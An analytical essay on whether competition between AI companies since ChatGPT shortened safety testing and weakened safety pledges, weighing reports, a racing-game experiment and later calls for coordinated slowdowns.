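OpenAI's board was unusual because it governed a nonprofit and had a duty to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. Still, companies do not tell their directors about every minor release, and OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be minor. Directors who learn of a launch from Twitter cannot ask beforehand how rivals might respond. Toner does not say in her account whether staff had tested the chatbot. The two-week deadline left little time to test the final version, although the chatbot and the model behind it predated the deadline.

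OpenAI was much more careful with GPT-4, which it revised and tested for seven months between the end of training and release. This may simply be because GPT-4 was further from finished than ChatGPT.

Microsoft's Bing launch undid part of this caution. People were using an early version of GPT-4 in Bing five weeks before OpenAI published the system card describing what its testers had found. The first users therefore had no account of the model's known dangers when they encountered the chatbot's Sydney persona. Microsoft had also tested an early GPT-4 in India in late 2022. Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that OpenAI's board did not know about those tests, and that this contributed to its later decision to remove Altman.

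In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its own level of safety. But OpenAI had a partner with access to GPT-4 and its own product and launch date, so OpenAI's decision to keep testing did not by itself keep GPT-4 from the public.

### Testing time since 2023

The best evidence that testing time later fell comes from an April 2025 report in the *Financial Times*. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that the company now gave staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its most powerful models, compared with several months before. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. The sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors.

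OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can do in hours what once took people weeks, but it works best for dangers that somebody already knows how to test for. Presumably, nobody yet knew how to test for the capabilities that took two months to find in GPT-4.

GPT-4 is also a high baseline for testing time because it was a large step beyond earlier models, whereas developers now release models more often and can reuse tests. A comparison starting with ChatGPT, which had a two-week deadline, might show no fall. The *Financial Times* comparison covers one company and mainly two models, so it supports the claim that OpenAI gave some testers far less time in 2025 than in 2022, but it cannot show how quickly testing time changed across the industry.

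More recent evidence from other companies concerns their safety pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the latest AI Safety Index, in which a panel of reviewers grades AI companies. The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic ranked first, with a C+. Four rivals loosening the same kind of promise looks more like a race to the bottom than anything in early 2023, although companies can also change a policy because they find it unworkable. A company that drops such a pledge might still test its models for just as long.

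### The claim that testing time fell by 40 to 60 percent

A January 2026 version of Longterm Wiki's *AI Development Racing Dynamics* gives a much more precise figure. It says competitive pressure has shortened safety evaluations at major AI labs by 40 to 60 percent since 2023, an estimate it attributes to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It mentions a "RAND AI Risk Assessment" but gives no method, sample or list of the labs involved.

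The same page has a table comparing how long safety work took before and after ChatGPT. Initial safety evaluations supposedly fell from 12–16 weeks to 4–6, tests by people trying to provoke dangerous behavior from 8–12 weeks to 2–4, alignment testing from 20–24 weeks to 6–8, and external review from 6–8 weeks to 1–2. The page gives the reductions as 68 to 80 percent, all outside the range attributed to RAND. The page's summary gives a different figure, a fall from 12 weeks to 4–6, which would be 50 to 67 percent. The only source for the table is an "analysis of public safety reports from major AI labs", and the page does not name the reports.

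Some of the numbers also conflict with known events. Another table on the page lists six weeks of safety evaluation for Claude, but Anthropic held back the finished chatbot for months of further testing. GPT-4 came out after ChatGPT and had seven months of testing and revision, longer than any period the wiki gives for that time. The page also puts the release of Meta's LLaMA five months after ChatGPT's, but the gap was less than three months.

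A second page, *Racing Dynamics*, repeats the week counts and credits them only to an "existing knowledge base page", which is almost certainly the Longterm Wiki page or an earlier version of it. It calls RAND's figure an "independent estimate" that corroborates the counts, and concludes that the agreement between "internal lab data" and outside analysis strengthens confidence in the result. But the sentence it quotes as RAND's own is nearly word for word Longterm Wiki's summary of RAND. The two pages are therefore one source, and the 40 to 60 percent figure does not match the week counts in either of them.

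Language models may have written much of the wiki's material. Its page data include a field called "llmSummary", which contains the claim, and the wiki's makers estimate that adding a basic page costs about $3 to $6. The figure could still be correct, but the use of a language model would explain how such exact numbers could appear without anyone having measured them. No RAND study containing the estimate can be found.

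## What observers concluded, and how far the events support them

By January 2023, people who worried about AI were already citing Google's response to ChatGPT as evidence of a race. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many writers on AI risk publish, drew on the *New York Times* report about the Green Lane and concluded that competition was eroding ethics and safety at Google. Altman responded to the same report on Twitter. According to ITPro's *Google's latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*, he said that by "recalibrate" Google meant taking more risk, and that OpenAI would not do the same. He also promised that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models became more powerful. That promise was easy to make, and it is hard to reconcile with the later report that the time OpenAI's testers had was cut from months to days.

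The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, said that AI companies had in recent months been "locked in an out-of-control race". It called on all of them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The letter assumed readers knew about the race and cited no particular launch. It asked for time to prepare, but did not ask companies to spend longer testing chatbots they had already built.

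Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award in computer science for his work on deep learning, announced on 1 May that he was leaving Google. He said Google had been a "proper steward" of its technology until the previous year, but that its competition with Microsoft might now be impossible to stop. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, responded that the company remained committed to a responsible approach (SiliconANGLE, 2023). DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes Hinton as saying that Google "has acted very responsibly". Presumably he thought Google had behaved well so far, but that the competition would make it harder to continue doing so.

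Some critics more concerned with present harms than future catastrophes agreed about the competition. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, called it "a race to the bottom". She proposed that regulators enforce existing laws.

### Anthropic's restraint as a signal

In an October 2023 paper for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, compared OpenAI with Anthropic. They defined a costly signal as one whose sender will lose something by backing down. OpenAI meant its system card for GPT-4 to show a commitment to safety. They argued that the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed that signal by pushing competitors to speed up their safety reviews or get around them. They thought Anthropic sent a better signal by delaying Claude's release, because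 it gave up revenue to show that it would not join in "frantic corner-cutting".

Anthropic's delay fits their definition only loosely, since the company would have earned money by backing down. But the delay certainly hurt its business. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast in February 2026 that it had lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. He also said Anthropic had feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported.

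Anthropic held back Claude's release, but the race began anyway because a rumor about the model was enough to hurry OpenAI. News that a rival has built a model can alarm a competitor almost as much as a launch. Anthropic would have had to tell rivals that it had a chatbot worth holding back to make its restraint visible, and that might have hurried them more. Its restraint may still have delayed the race, which could have started months earlier if Anthropic had released Claude by the summer of 2022.

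### OpenAI's forecast of its own effect

OpenAI tried to predict how launching GPT-4 would affect its rivals. In the system card attached to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gives acceleration risk as one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch. It also recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including waiting another six months and publicizing GPT-4 more quietly than OpenAI had publicized GPT-3, its 2020 model.

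OpenAI kept to its March date, and the system card does not explain why it decided against the delay. The company wrote that recent launches had shown that limiting publicity only does so much when a new capability is easy to use. It was presumably referring to ChatGPT, which it had introduced as a modest "research preview".

The card does not give the size of the predicted effects, and OpenAI called its method experimental. If the forecasters expected only a small benefit from the delay, going ahead may have been reasonable. GPT-4 would also still have been in Bing if only OpenAI had delayed. But OpenAI knew its launch date could affect how fast others moved, and it kept to the date after forecasters it had recruited said a later one would be safer in this respect.

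### Rivals launched sooner

Google's 100-day deadline shows that ChatGPT hurried it, but how much time it gained depends on when it would have launched a chatbot otherwise.

Pichai gave his own estimate at a conference in October 2025. "In a different world", he said, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. If he was counting from ChatGPT's release, that would have been the spring of 2023, when Google opened Bard to the public, so ChatGPT hardly changed the date. If he was counting from Bard's launch, ChatGPT brought the launch forward by a few months. Pichai had a reason to suggest that Google had been close behind, because he was explaining how OpenAI had beaten him.

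John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, had given a less flattering account a week after Google announced Bard. In a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2023), he said Google had been hesitant because it "didn't think it was really ready for a product yet". He thought generative AI was still one to two years from being truly useful to the broader public. If Google had waited for that, it would have launched in 2024 or 2025, though Hennessy was not describing a launch plan. His remark deserves some weight because he made it at the time and it did not help his company.

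ITPro noted that nobody outside Google knew whether it had moved Bard's date, and that other reports had pointed to May. May is a weak baseline, though, because Google was preparing products for its May conference as part of its response to ChatGPT. The deadline and Hennessy's account seem to fit best with Google having moved the date up by at least several months, but the evidence is not conclusive.

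Google's commercial reason for caution predated ChatGPT. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report that two Google researchers had built a promising chatbot more than two years earlier, and that executives feared it could hurt a search advertising business worth more than $200 billion. In 2025, Pichai gave an explanation that was also partly about reputation, saying the chatbot had not reached a level where people "would have been okay with Google putting out that product".

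One could therefore say that ChatGPT made a dominant company stop stalling, and that this had little to do with safety. For users, it makes no difference why a company keeps an unreliable product off the market. The motive matters more for predicting what companies will do next, because a company that is careful to protect its income will become less careful once a competitor threatens that income more than mistakes do.

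### They took less care

A company can launch a model earlier without being less careful. OpenAI argues that it learns things from releasing a model that it cannot learn in private. For example, according to the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI used data from people's use of earlier models to make GPT-4 harder to trick into breaking its rules. OpenAI's customers were also already using the model behind ChatGPT widely, and Imbrie and colleagues think this is probably why the company did less safety testing for that launch. Releasing a weak model early and fixing what goes wrong may be safer than releasing a strong one after long private testing.

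This defense works better for OpenAI than for Google. Google already had warnings from its own staff and a written risk evaluation, so it did not need public feedback to learn that Bard gave dangerous advice. Releasing a product to get public feedback may also hurry competitors, an effect that a company's own safety review will not pick up. A company can get some of the same information from a small group of users, as Google had been doing with LaMDA.

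Market discipline did little to protect the review either. Investors sold Alphabet shares in February over Bard's mistake about the telescope, but Google still opened Bard to the public in March despite its reviewers' objections. If executives took the fall in the share price as a warning about carelessness, it did not persuade them to follow the reviewers' advice.

Google is the only company in the episode for which there is good evidence that a rival's launch led it to relax a safety standard. A race to the bottom requires other companies to relax theirs in response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, July 2026) studied that kind of response in an online game where pairs of participants played companies developing a technology. Every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one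 step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more each round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending with each further round.

The player who had gone further won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game.

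A race should last nine rounds on average. Under these rules, two players who always chose Safe would each expect about 59 points, while two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 61 in the 10 percent version, 27 in the 60 percent version and 7 in the 90 percent version. In the two riskier versions, both players do much worse if they always choose Unsafe, as in a race to the bottom. People still chose Unsafe frequently in all three versions.

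The researchers recruited 471 people and analyzed 2,888 choices by 338 of them. Neither of their main predictions held. Players played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and people who were more willing to gamble in a separate task did not choose Unsafe more often. An analysis the researchers had not planned found that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled after the opponent did.

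The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often mainly when both players had just chosen Safe, and this result is statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with those in the lead more likely to choose it again.

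The experiment supports the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, though the researchers warn against treating the association as causal. The participants were members of the public playing for small stakes, with no safety staff to object and no regulators to answer to. Setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a company's unsafe product can hurt everyone else.

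### Preparation time shrank

ChatGPT's success changed research as well as products. Pichai said in 2025 that Google had since started its Gemini models, merged its two main AI laboratories and been "rapidly iterating". A separate evaluation in OpenAI's GPT-4 system card found that the model was most likely to affect other countries by raising demand there for competing products. More money and staff for AI research would normally bring very capable systems closer.

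How much of this is due to ChatGPT depends on what would have happened without it. GPT-4 had finished training before ChatGPT came out, and Anthropic already had Claude. If Pichai is right that Google was only months from its own launch, the boom might have begun in 2023 anyway, and the world had a few months less to prepare because of OpenAI's decision. The lost time would be greater if Google would have waited as long as Hennessy's remarks suggest, or if a more cautious launch would have attracted less attention.

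The boom also made more people worry about AI. The open letter and Hinton's warning both came within about five months of ChatGPT's release. If such warnings brought more people into safety research, that research may have progressed faster even as the time left for it shrank. This effect is hard to measure, and it would have to be large to offset a lasting speedup in AI research.

The pressure continued after the first round of launches. In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a code red at OpenAI. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*, reports that he moved resources to ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising. He also told staff that a new model, which beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own evaluations, would come out the following week. OpenAI had delayed a source of income to respond to a rival. The episode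 fits the perpetual race that Askell and colleagues describe, although nothing in the reported memo suggests that OpenAI shortened a safety review.

### The same would happen with dangerous systems

The chatbots of 2023 could give bad advice and upset people, but they could not cause a catastrophe. A company might reasonably skimp on testing a product like that and still be careful with one that could kill thousands of people.

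*Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, a forum post about a later Anthropic model, explains why small harms might still matter. If OpenAI releases a model three months early in response to a rival, it cannot save much of that time on training, because the new model has to beat the rival's, so it may cut safety testing or product development. Less testing of a harmless model does little direct damage, but it could set a precedent that the company follows when a model is dangerous.

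OpenAI's most careful launch of the period already had a gap of this kind. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, early versions of GPT-4 to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The center found these versions ineffective at this, but it never had access to the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. The system card says that a reliable judgment would require tests on the final version, and OpenAI released it without them. The early results gave little cause for alarm, and there is no evidence that competition caused the gap.

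Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is more direct evidence because it concerned dangerous systems. The company had promised to pause development or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that promise, citing competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that pausing would help nobody if rivals carried on.

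A company may blame its competitors for a change it wanted to make anyway. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, says that Anthropic's policies had never done enough to prevent harm and that it was now dropping a "veneer of safety". If she is right, the pledge had constrained Anthropic less than it seemed to, and its removal is weaker evidence of competitive pressure.

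Two months later, Anthropic did hold back a model it considered dangerous. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, recounts that the company published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave only selected partners access, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic wanted defenders to have time to prepare before other developers had similar models. Evidently, a company under heavy competitive pressure can still refuse a general release when the danger is specific and easy to see. But Anthropic had already built the model and expected others to catch up, so holding it back protected time for testing more than time for preparation.

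By autumn 2026, the leaders of several AI companies were saying publicly that they wanted to slow down together. Altman said in an interview that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and he hinted at a coordinated plan (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Amodei proposed common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the obstacles, including the companies' desire for profit, competition with China and opposition from President Trump.

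In these statements, the companies say they would prefer a slower pace if their rivals kept to it too, which is largely missing from the evidence of 2023. Such statements are easy to make, but some were accompanied by actions that put the company at a disadvantage. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, which hurt its competitive position. OpenAI also published figures showing how well its models predict text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of openness should make restraint easier to sustain, because secrecy gives firms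 a reason to break a truce.

Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. Developers would raise these limits only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The proposal did not specify the first limit. Four days later, Anthropic published its own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out that this one ignores the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay below such a limit and still make its models much more capable.
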